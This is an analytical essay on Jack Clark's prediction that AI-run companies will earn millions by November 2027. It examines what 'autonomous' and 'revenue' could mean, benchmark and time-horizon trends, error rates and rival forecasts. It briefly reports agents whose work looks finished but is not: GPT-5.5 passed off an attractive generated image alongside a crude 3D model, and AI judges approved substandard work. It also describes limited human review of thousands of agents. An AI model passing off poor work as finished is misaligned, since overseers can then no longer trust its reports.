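# Jack Clark's prediction that companies run by AI will earn millions by November 2027

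## What Clark predicted and what would fulfil it

In a public lecture at the University of Oxford in May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, predicted that "autonomous companies" would exist by November 2027. He meant businesses run by AI systems, with revenue in the tens of millions of dollars (or in the millions, according to press reports). The prediction, one of several dated ones in the lecture, is a single sentence, and whether it comes true depends a good deal on what counts as a company run by AI and as its revenue.

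Clark gave the lecture on 20 May 2026. More than 400 people attended, according to the university's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab, 2026), which hosted the lecture with Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that wants to bring philosophy into the building of AI. Clark began as a technology journalist, became policy director at OpenAI, and then helped found Anthropic, where he is Head of Public Benefit. He published the text of the lecture in *Import AI*, his weekly newsletter, which has more than 100,000 readers.

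Anthropic sells access to its Claude AI models. A company run by AI would have to pay Anthropic or a competitor for more or less every decision it makes, so Anthropic stands to gain if such companies appear, and probably also if customers and investors expect them to. As a founder, Clark has a large personal interest too. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each in record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, by Sloan, puts each stake at roughly 1.3% of the company, worth about $24 billion by the end of the first day's trading. *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (CIOL, 2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion for a funding round in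 the month of Clark's lecture, at which a 1.3% stake would be worth about $12.5 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though Sloan notes that they can revoke the pledge.

This is a reason to give Clark's word little weight as evidence on its own, but not a reason to think the forecast false. The lecture was not simply a sales pitch, since Clark told the audience that slowing AI development would probably be good if the world could coordinate on it. A sceptic might reply that warnings about a product's power also advertise it. Clark is also in a position to help make the forecast come true. Introducing a speech to the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it.

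### The sentence and its variants

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that in November 2027 "autonomous companies exist which generate tens of millions of dollars in revenue". He gave only the month, but the prediction falls between April 2027 and April 2028 in his list. He added that multiple "human & AI companies" will by then have revenue of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Elsewhere in the list, he predicted that a team of humans and an AI system will make a discovery in April 2027 that later wins a Nobel Prize, that two-legged robots will start useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028, and that AI systems will be able to design their own successors in December 2028.

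The Guardian reported a lower figure. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which relays the Guardian's story, says companies "run solely by AIs" would generate millions of dollars in revenue within 18 months. Eighteen months from the lecture is 20 November 2027, so the dates agree and only the amount differs. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), published two days after the lecture, also draws on the Guardian report but describes the companies as "AI-led enterprises", a phrase that could also describe a business full of human staff.

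The transcript in Clark's newsletter may not give the figure he spoke aloud, because he lightly edited the talk for readers and replaced one passage with a summary. Cosmos Institute's *Explore the future, or retreat from the present* (2026) refers readers to that transcript and is accompanied by a video of the lecture. An audience member's account, *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026), describes the timeline slide but omits the prediction about companies. A comment below the account, apparently from Clark, praises its accuracy, but the account has a joint team winning the Nobel Prize in April 2027, while Clark's text has only the discovery happening then. Nobody returned to autonomous companies in the conversation after the lecture, which Cosmos Institute published separately.

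The written accounts therefore don't settle whether Clark said "millions" or "tens of millions". It seems more likely that a reporter kept the vaguer word than that Clark raised the number afterwards, since tens of millions are also millions and a tenfold change would be more than light editing, but this is a guess. It is safer to use both thresholds, $10 million from Clark's own text and $1 million from the press version.

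Clark gave no probability for this prediction. He came closest later in the lecture, when he put "fully autonomous companies" first in a list of scenarios that "seem likely", but he gave no date for them. Without a probability, it is harder to know how much to learn from the outcome, since a miss would be much stronger evidence of poor judgement if he had been 95% confident than if he had been 55% confident. Clark does sometimes give odds. *Anthropic*, a Russian-language news item on the-geek.ru, reports that he put the chance of an AI system able to train its own successor at about 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

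### Agents and harnesses

An AI model such as Claude takes in text and produces text. On its own it can draft an email to a supplier but can't send it. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as an email account, a browser and a bank card, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person spelling out each one. The model reads a description of the current situation and chooses an action, ordinary software carries out the action and reports the result, and the cycle repeats.

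The harness is the software around the model. It connects the tools, starts the agent on a schedule, and sets limits, such as a cap on spending. It also stores notes between sessions, because the model has no memory of yesterday's orders unless something saves them and includes them in the model's input.

To judge whether a company is autonomous, you have to look at the harness, because people usually write it and it can hide human control. If the harness holds every payment above $500 until the owner approves it, the agent runs only the cheap parts of the business and makes suggestions about the rest. An owner who never approves anything but rewrites the agent's instructions every week is also managing the business. There is no sharp line between finishing the set-up and continuing to manage, but work that is still going on after a year of trading is hard to call set-up.

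### Three readings of "autonomous"

Clark did not define the word. It could cover at least these arrangements:

- Strict reading: after set-up, no person decides, approves or works in the business.
- Middle reading: AI makes all the operating decisions. People own the business, sign where the law requires it, and may do physical work under the AI's direction.
- Loose reading: AI does most of the work, but a person sets the direction and approves major decisions.

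An online poster shop would meet the strict reading if an agent picked the designs, set prices, bought advertisements, answered complaints and sent each order to a printing firm, and the founder never logged in. The printing firm's staff wouldn't count against it because, like the electricity supplier's staff, they work for a separate business that would serve any customer. If a hired helper packed the posters in a garage on the agent's instructions and the founder signed the tax return, the shop would fail the strict reading but still meet the middle one. If the agent proposed a range of designs each season and the founder chose among them, the shop would meet only the loose reading.

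A harder case is the owner who could step in at any time but never does. If the owner leaves the agent alone, no person has decided anything, and it seems right to count the shop as run by AI. But an owner who reads the agent's plans every morning and lets them go ahead is in effect approving them.

The loose reading fits Clark's text badly, mainly because he followed the sentence about autonomous companies directly with one about "human & AI companies". A firm in which AI does most of the work while a person sets direction is clearly a human-and-AI company, and if it also counted as autonomous, the two sentences would describe the same firms. Clark also expected the human-and-AI companies to have at least ten times the revenue, which makes sense if removing people altogether is harder, but makes little sense if the categories overlap.

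The rest of the lecture also supports this. Clark's list of likely scenarios separates fully autonomous companies from corporations with about 10,000 AI workers per human, in which a very small group of people does what a huge staff does today. He also described an Anthropic experiment in which one researcher set some of the initial directions and nine AI agents carried out the research. He presented this as an example of how teams of people will work, on top of what he called a pyramid of digital labour. So Clark clearly had the loose arrangement in mind and did not call it "autonomous".

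This argument is somewhat weaker if "human & AI companies" is read literally, because such companies with billions in revenue already existed in 2026. Anthropic was one, since Clark told the audience that Claude writes most of the company's code. It would be odd for him to forecast for late 2027 something already true of his own employer, so either he had a narrower kind of company in mind, perhaps the one with a tiny human staff, or he chose the words quickly. If he chose them quickly, the contrast is weaker evidence, but he was still distinguishing companies with humans in them from companies without, which is the point at issue.

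Choosing between the strict and middle readings is harder. The word "fully" in the list of scenarios favours the strict one, as does the Guardian's "solely", if that reflects what Clark said and not a reporter's gloss. The contrast with companies that include humans, read plainly, also favours it.

Clark's description of fully autonomous companies as "run by AIs, possibly for AIs" suggests the middle reading. It defines the companies by who runs them, and "possibly" implies that a company AIs run for the benefit of human owners would also count. His timeline also hints at this reading, since he expected two-legged robots to begin useful work beside tradespeople only in April 2028, five months after the autonomous companies. On that schedule, much physical work would still need people in November 2027, so an autonomous company would have to do business purely online, buy its physical work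 from other firms, or have people working under the AI's direction.

The middle reading looks like the fairest test, though only the strict reading would leave no room for argument. A company that met only the loose reading would be a near miss, and it would be a mistake to count it as a success.

The phrase "for AIs" could mean that AIs receive the profits or that they are the customers. Clark also speculated about "machine currencies" and exchange rates between a human and a machine economy, which suggests that he was thinking of trade among AIs. Such trade would complicate any count of revenue. If two agents sell the same $1,000 report back and forth 10,000 times, each records $5 million in sales, though neither has gained anything of value. But there is no reason to exclude money that a person or an ordinary firm spends at the company through a purchasing agent.

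### What counts as revenue

Clark's forecast mentions only revenue, the money a business receives from customers before costs, and not profit, which is what remains after costs. A company could therefore fulfil it while losing money. Many companies have revenue but lose money, including Anthropic. CIOL reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion and an operating loss of about $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

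High revenue is also much easier to achieve than profit, because a company can sell at a loss. For example, an agent could buy popular electronics and resell them for 5% less than it paid. It would easily find customers, and it could reach $10 million in sales while losing about half a million dollars plus running costs. A backer who wanted the headline could afford that. Clark's sentence doesn't rule this out, though it would be weak evidence for the kind of economic change that the lecture was about. A report of an autonomous company's revenue is therefore much more informative if it also gives the company's costs.

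Young technology companies often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not a full year's sales. Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), gives an annualised figure of $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October 2026. Actual revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, and $33.24 billion in the year up to the end of September. These figures are all correct, and they differ because sales were growing quickly.

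The gap can be even wider in a very new company. If sales double every month and reach $833,000 in the latest month, the company can truthfully claim annualised revenue of $10 million, although it has taken in about $1.7 million over the past twelve months.

Clark did not say which measure of revenue he meant. "Generate tens of millions of dollars in revenue" most naturally refers to a year's sales, since people usually describe a company's size that way. It could also reasonably mean the annualised figure for November 2027 or the total since the company began.

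### Other gaps in the wording

Clark wrote "companies", so read literally, the prediction requires more than one success. He probably wouldn't insist on this. He wrote "multiple" about the human-and-AI companies but not about the autonomous ones, which may mean that he expected only a few. In practice, one clear case would settle most of what people want to know, which is whether an autonomous company of this size is possible.

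Clark's sentence most naturally means that each company must reach the revenue threshold, rather than all of them together. The distinction matters because a thousand automated shops with $10,000 each in yearly sales have $10 million in total. If that sufficed, the forecast would be about how many people set up small automated shops, and would have little to do with whether AI can run a substantial business.

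Clark also left open where the company comes from. An investor could buy an established software business with $12 million a year in subscriptions, dismiss the staff and hand operations to an agent. The next day, the company would be autonomous even on the strict reading, and its revenue would be above Clark's threshold. But people would have earned nearly all of that revenue by building the product and finding the customers. If one counts from the first day, the investor could fulfil the prediction just by buying the business. The obvious remedy is to wait. If sales hold up for a year under the agent's management, the agent deserves a good part of the credit.

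Clark did not say who would judge his prediction or by what test. Anthropic's own figures come from the filings it had to make before selling shares to the public. A small private company faces no such requirement, and the first news of its revenue will probably come from a founder, who has good reasons to quote the most flattering measure and to understate how often people step in. Records from a bank or a payment processor could confirm the sales. An outsider would need something like the harness's log of every human approval, correction and change of instructions to confirm the autonomy, and a company has no ordinary reason to publish that. Disputes about a claimed success therefore seem more likely to be about the autonomy than the money.

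### Two test cases

The first example is a hypothetical program that trades shares with $5 million of its owner's money and gains $12 million in a good year. It seems to meet the strict reading, because no person decides or approves anything after set-up, and its gain is above $10 million.

A trading program should not count, mainly because its gains are not revenue in the relevant sense. The program has no paying customers; its owner has made a profitable investment. Counting turnover, the total value of everything the program sells, would be worse. A program with $100,000 that bought and sold its whole holding once on each of about 250 trading days would record $25 million in "sales" while perhaps earning nothing. Automated trading is also decades old. If it qualified, the forecast would have come true long before Clark made it, and an interpretation that makes a prediction already true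 is usually a bad one.

The verdict changes if the program manages other people's money for a fee, since fees are revenue. At a fee of 2% a year, $10 million in revenue requires $500 million from clients. It would then be necessary to check whether AI also found the clients, dealt with the regulators and answered clients' questions about losses. If people did all that, the company would not be run by AI, even though its trading was automated.

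The second case involves a crypto token, a digital asset that anyone can create and that trades at whatever price buyers will pay. Suppose an AI agent with a large social media following holds a token that its fans created. The price soars, and the agent's holdings are worth $20 million on paper.

A rise in the price of something one owns is not revenue either. The agent also might not receive $20 million if it tried to sell, because a large sale of a thinly traded token drives the price down. So the case as described would not fulfil the prediction, however independent the agent is. There may also be no company in any ordinary sense, just an agent with access to a digital wallet.

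Some variants come closer to fulfilling the prediction. If the agent creates the token and sells it to the public, buyers pay it money, but most of them presumably hope to resell at a higher price. That makes the payment resemble an investment, and money from investors is not revenue. If each token buys an hour of the agent's services, the payment looks like an ordinary sale. If the agent collects a small fee whenever people trade the token, the fees are also revenue, though precarious. In all of these variants, it matters who controls the wallet, because a person who holds the keys and decides when to sell has made the most important decision in the business.

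The trading program and the token both pass the autonomy test comparatively easily because there is so little business to run, with no suppliers, stock or complaints. A definition based only on human involvement would include them, so the requirement of paying customers is needed to exclude them. The meaning of "revenue" therefore matters nearly as much to the forecast as the meaning of "autonomous".

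### The thresholds as daily sales

Experiments with AI-run businesses often last only weeks or months, so the table converts the yearly thresholds into shorter periods. A company with $1 million in yearly sales takes in about $2,740 a day, and one with $10 million takes in about $27,400. "Millions" could be read strictly as at least $2 million and "tens of millions" as at least $20 million, so the table includes those figures too. The last column gives the number of customers a company would need if it sold only a $20 monthly subscription.

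| Sales in a year | Average per day | Average per month | Subscribers at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2,740 | $83,300 | 4,170 |
| $2 million | $5,480 | $166,700 | 8,330 |
| $10 million | $27,400 | $833,300 | 41,700 |
| $20 million | $54,800 | $1,666,700 | 83,300 |

A shop whose average customer spends $10 would need 274 purchases a day to meet the press version of the threshold, which a busy single location might manage. To meet Clark's own version, it would need 2,740 a day. That is well beyond most single shops, so a business that met it would more likely be a chain, a large online retailer or a software company. A software company can serve its ten-thousandth customer with little more work than its hundredth.

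The choice of measure also affects how much time a company has left to qualify. If the test is a full year of actual sales up to the end of November 2027, that year began on 1 December 2026. A company would have to average $27,400 a day from now on, or start lower and grow very fast to make up the difference. If annualised revenue is enough, a company that doesn't yet exist could open in summer 2027 and still qualify with a single month of $833,000 in revenue.

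Together, the answers to these questions can change the amount required by a factor of about 480. On the most lenient reading, which uses the press figure, annualised revenue and one company, a single month with $83,300 in sales would fulfil the prediction. The most demanding reading requires at least two companies with at least $20 million each over a full year, or at least $40 million in total.

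## The argument from trends in AI capability

Clark gave no separate argument for autonomous companies. He spent the first part of the lecture on a graph of AI progress and the second on changes inside Anthropic, then presented his dated predictions as an extension of the graph. The reasoning seems to go roughly like this:

1. AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests have risen for years, fairly predictably, as developers used more data and more computing power ("compute").
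2. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, so some further progress is already locked in.
3. Inside Anthropic, better models have moved people from doing work to delegating it and checking the results.
4. One person can already direct a team of agents through a research project, and the number of agents per person will keep rising.
5. So AI systems will soon be able to run whole companies.

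The first four claims hold up fairly well, with qualifications. The fifth is much harder to infer from them, because every example in the lecture still involves a person. Going from one agent per person to nine, or to 10,000, changes how much the person can get done, but it doesn't show that the work can be done without them.

### Benchmark scores and committed compute

Clark's graph showed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines more than 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which allows it to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work.

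Epoch AI estimates that scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points has accompanied each doubling in the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. At that rate, 14 points a year means a sevenfold annual increase in task length, and 16.4 points means nearly a tenfold one.

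Clark's point about spending is plausible too, though compute may matter less than he suggested. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,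 so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

Committed spending also doesn't determine which skills will improve. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Many business decisions are hard to verify. For example, no automatic test can show whether a brand name is good.

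Epoch AI has also tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on the ECI, the Epoch AI index that Clark relied on, so a model can lead that index and still fall short of an ordinary Epoch AI employee.

### Time horizons

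METR's time horizons are easier to relate to work than index points. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long the agent can run unattended.

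Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT); 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tests could reliably measure. According to Naam, its 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

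The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and the suite had few that were too hard for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's evidence in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Even so, METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline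 above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The same article gives a doubling time of four months for the original graph. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 4 hours in April 2026 to about 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by Clark's date of November 2027. Running a small business for a year takes one person something like 2,000 hours, so on this calculation agents would still be far short of that.

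However, it isn't obvious that a business is one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and much of the work in an online poster shop is like that, since each order or complaint is short and has little to do with the one before. Deciding which posters to stock over a year is closer to a long task, because each month's sales should change the next month's plan. An agent with a horizon of a few days might therefore handle nearly all of the shop's tasks and still do its long-term planning badly.

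Critics also object to what the horizons measure. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher reliability to follow the same trend from a lower starting point. That is reasonable for software, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences, which METR acknowledges, between its tasks and real ones. All of METR's tasks are scored automatically, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. A business differs in all these respects. Rivals respond to its prices, its cash can run out, and it can't easily take back a false claim in an advertisement.

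### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work closer to what people would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was $632.60, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

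The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from better harnesses, which let agents use more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise each piece of work until it approved it or the money ran out.

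The odds of success grew about sevenfold in those eight months, bringing the automation rate to 15.8%. If the odds kept growing at that pace for another sixteen months, until roughly Clark's date, the rate would be about 90%. This is a crude projection from two points, and the harness changed between them, but it shows that a low score today is weak evidence against a high one in late 2027.

At the measured rate, though, a general freelance agency would be a poor business. To take in $1 million a year at the average price, it would need about 1,580 accepted projects. If clients accepted only work as good as a professional's, the agency would have to attempt about 10,000 projects and would disappoint more than 8,000 clients. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, so computing for those attempts could cost $1.5 million. An agency would do better to take only the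 kinds of job that its agents do well, or to sell rougher work cheaply.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons for these projects, but the method didn't fit because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. So a longer time horizon in software doesn't reliably show which parts of a business an agent could take over.

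### Delegation inside AI companies

The evidence for Clark's third claim comes mainly from his own workplace. When he returned from parental leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing Opus 4.6 instead. He said people were moving to a "verification layer" on top of the AI systems' work, and that one of the biggest tasks was working out how people could usefully get out of the way.

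Later figures show the same trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but didn't operate fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use without a person. A company that met the middle reading would need similar autonomy for all its operating decisions.

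Human oversight can already be very limited in some respects. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the system for reviewing their past activity passed only about 50 cases a week to people. But these reviews are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, and researchers still choose the projects and judge the results. In Clark's example of nine research agents, a person also chose the direction, and the agents didn't have to find customers.

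OpenAI's data are more useful for judging reliability, because they cover tasks that its researchers delegated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can also need substantial correction by people, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

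Naam uses the same data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. Naam's adjusted estimate is that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This seems a good reason not to read benchmark horizons literally, but the 80% threshold may make progress look slower than it is. If agents fail at some kinds of work almost regardless of length, they will miss 80% even on short tasks, although their success on long ones has nearly tripled since March.

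The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. A company with $1 million in yearly sales could barely afford the median researcher's agents. A shop needs far less computing than an AI laboratory, and Clark's prediction doesn't require a profit. But the cost still limits how often a small company can pay for agents to check and retry their work.

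### From tasks to a company

At Anthropic, a large speed-up in individual work seems to have produced a much smaller one in the company's overall progress. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's rate of progress had not quite doubled. The comparison is loose because the first figure is self-reported and describes the newest model, while the second covers a whole year.

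METR found something similar when it had AI agents and people improve the training of a small language model on the same budget, at several budget sizes. Agents did better on small budgets, but people overtook them at a budget between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest, so that threshold is probably higher now.

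An AI that succeeds at individual tasks may still fail to run a company, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a large custom order takes 1,000 steps, each of which succeeds 99.9% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the order. The chance of completing the order is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per step, it is about 1 in 23,000. To complete the order 95% of the time, an agent could make no more than about one error in every 19,500 steps.

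If a checker finds and fixes nine errors in ten, the 37% rises to about 90%. Human businesses also depend on catching errors, since their staff make mistakes constantly and learn of them from colleagues, invoices and angry customers.

A company without staff would have to rely mostly on AI checkers, which may miss the same errors as the AI workers. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models' work. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people approved 6.3%. Even if the judge approved everything that people did, about two-thirds of the work it approved was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and a checker had to open the model to notice the problem. The judge struggled to operate professional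 software, much as the AI workers did. If no available checker can detect 30% of errors, the 1,000-step order succeeds at most 74% of the time, however many checkers the company adds.

Most business mistakes, however, are recoverable. A shop that handles 1,000 separate orders at 99.9% accuracy will owe one refund on average. The greater danger is a rare error that the company can't recover from, such as spending all its cash on stock that nobody wants. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day. If one decision in 10,000 is ruinous, the company has less than a 3% chance of surviving a year. If one in a million is, the chance is about 96%. None of the benchmarks above measures the rate of ruinous errors. The owner can reduce it when setting up the harness, for example with a firm cap on any single purchase.

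### Many attempts

The arithmetic so far concerns one company, but Clark's prediction requires only a few successes somewhere in the world. Suppose 10,000 people each set up an agent to run a business, and each business independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching the revenue threshold. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, again about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the plural "companies" requires at least two, the chance is 26%.

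This is probably the best argument for taking the prediction seriously despite the weak results on real work. An agent that nearly always fails could still produce the few cases needed if enough people try. But the outcome depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. At the same odds, the chance of at least one success is only about 10% with 1,000 attempts, but close to 100% with 100,000.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the attempts are independent. Thousands of businesses would run on models from a handful of developers, and a weakness in one model would affect every business that used it. METR saw this on a small scale when it gave GPT-5 repeated attempts at tasks near its time horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, where even 10,000 attempts would presumably have achieved little.

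Suppose there is a 90% chance that current models share a flaw that would make every attempt fail. If they don't share one, each business has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. The average chance per business is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%. Without the flaw, about ten businesses would succeed on average, so requiring at least two successes, as the plural in Clark's sentence does, barely lowers the chance.

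The truth is probably somewhere between the two calculations. Owners will choose different markets and write different harnesses, which makes the attempts less alike. But agents built on the same model may favour the same products, and a thousand similar poster shops would compete for the same customers. Developers will probably release several new models before November 2027. If one of them fixes a flaw that the businesses share, a long run of failures could end quite suddenly.

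### What the trends leave out

The trends mostly measure how well AI can produce things, especially software, analysis and writing. A business also needs to decide what to sell, find people who want it and give them a reason to trust the seller. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients, and each project starts with a brief from a client who has already decided to pay, so an automation rate of 100% on the index wouldn't show that an agent could win its own customers.

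Cheaper production may even make it harder to win customers. If one agent can build a decent invoicing app in an afternoon, other agents can too, and the price is likely to fall. The hard part of reaching $10 million a year would be persuading tens of thousands of subscribers to choose this app over hundreds like it.

Choosing what to make takes judgement, which is where the evidence for AI is weakest. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers told the company its agents lacked "research taste", though one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Clark said something similar about hiring at Anthropic, where people are now limited less by what they can do than by what projects they can imagine. This is a reason to keep people in the business, at least for now.

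Like coding, selling produces some results that are easy to measure. An agent can run 200 versions of an advertisement and see by evening which ones brought in orders, much as it can run a program to see whether it works. This favours businesses whose customers make small, quick purchases. A contract with a large company can take months to win, and by then it is hard to tell which decision made the difference.

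Large customers would probably also be the slowest to trust a company without people. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Someone who buys a $15 poster, however, may not know or care who runs the shop. An agent can also sell through an online marketplace, which provides shoppers, payments and refunds for a fee. The most plausible candidate for Clark's prediction is therefore a seller of cheap software or goods that relies heavily on another company's platform to reach customers and gain their trust. That platform can change its terms or close the seller's account.

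## Forecasts by others, and Clark's earlier ones

Since 2023, three other leaders of AI companies have publicly predicted that AI would allow a business to make a lot of money with one person or none. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what has happened so far.

### Suleyman, Altman and Amodei

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI work, came closest to Clark's idea. The original Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman thought chatbots had made it uninformative, and in June 2023 he proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to Fortune (2023). He also predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*.

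That deadline passed in mid-2025. The prediction set no minimum for sales, so selling one AI-designed T-shirt would arguably satisfy it. The test itself has no deadline. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman still called it the next big milestone he was watching for. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter post that draws on an interview with Suleyman, claims that AI is already passing the test. A convincing pass would need accounts that show the starting money, the profit and how much people helped.

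Suleyman's test is financially harder to meet than Clark's prediction, which requires only revenue and sets no limit on the starting money. Turning $100,000 into $1 million means gaining $900,000, and a shop with a 10% profit margin would need $9 million in sales to do that. An agent that passed the test through ordinary retail would therefore probably come close to Clark's $10 million, but an autonomous company could reach $10 million in revenue and still fail the test.

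Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview in early 2024 that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on "the first year that there is a one-person billion-dollar company", according to Fortune (2024). He said it "now will happen" but named no year. Fortune took "billion-dollar" to mean the company's valuation, not its sales.

In May 2025 a reporter asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. He answered "2026", with 70 to 80% confidence, according to SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026). He thought the most likely candidates were proprietary trading, developer tools and automated customer service (Frey, *The First Trillion-Dollar Company With No Employees*, 2026). A firm that trades only its own money could therefore fulfil Amodei's forecast, but not Clark's. A year after making the forecast,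 Amodei said "We're actually on track to achieve it", according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge*.

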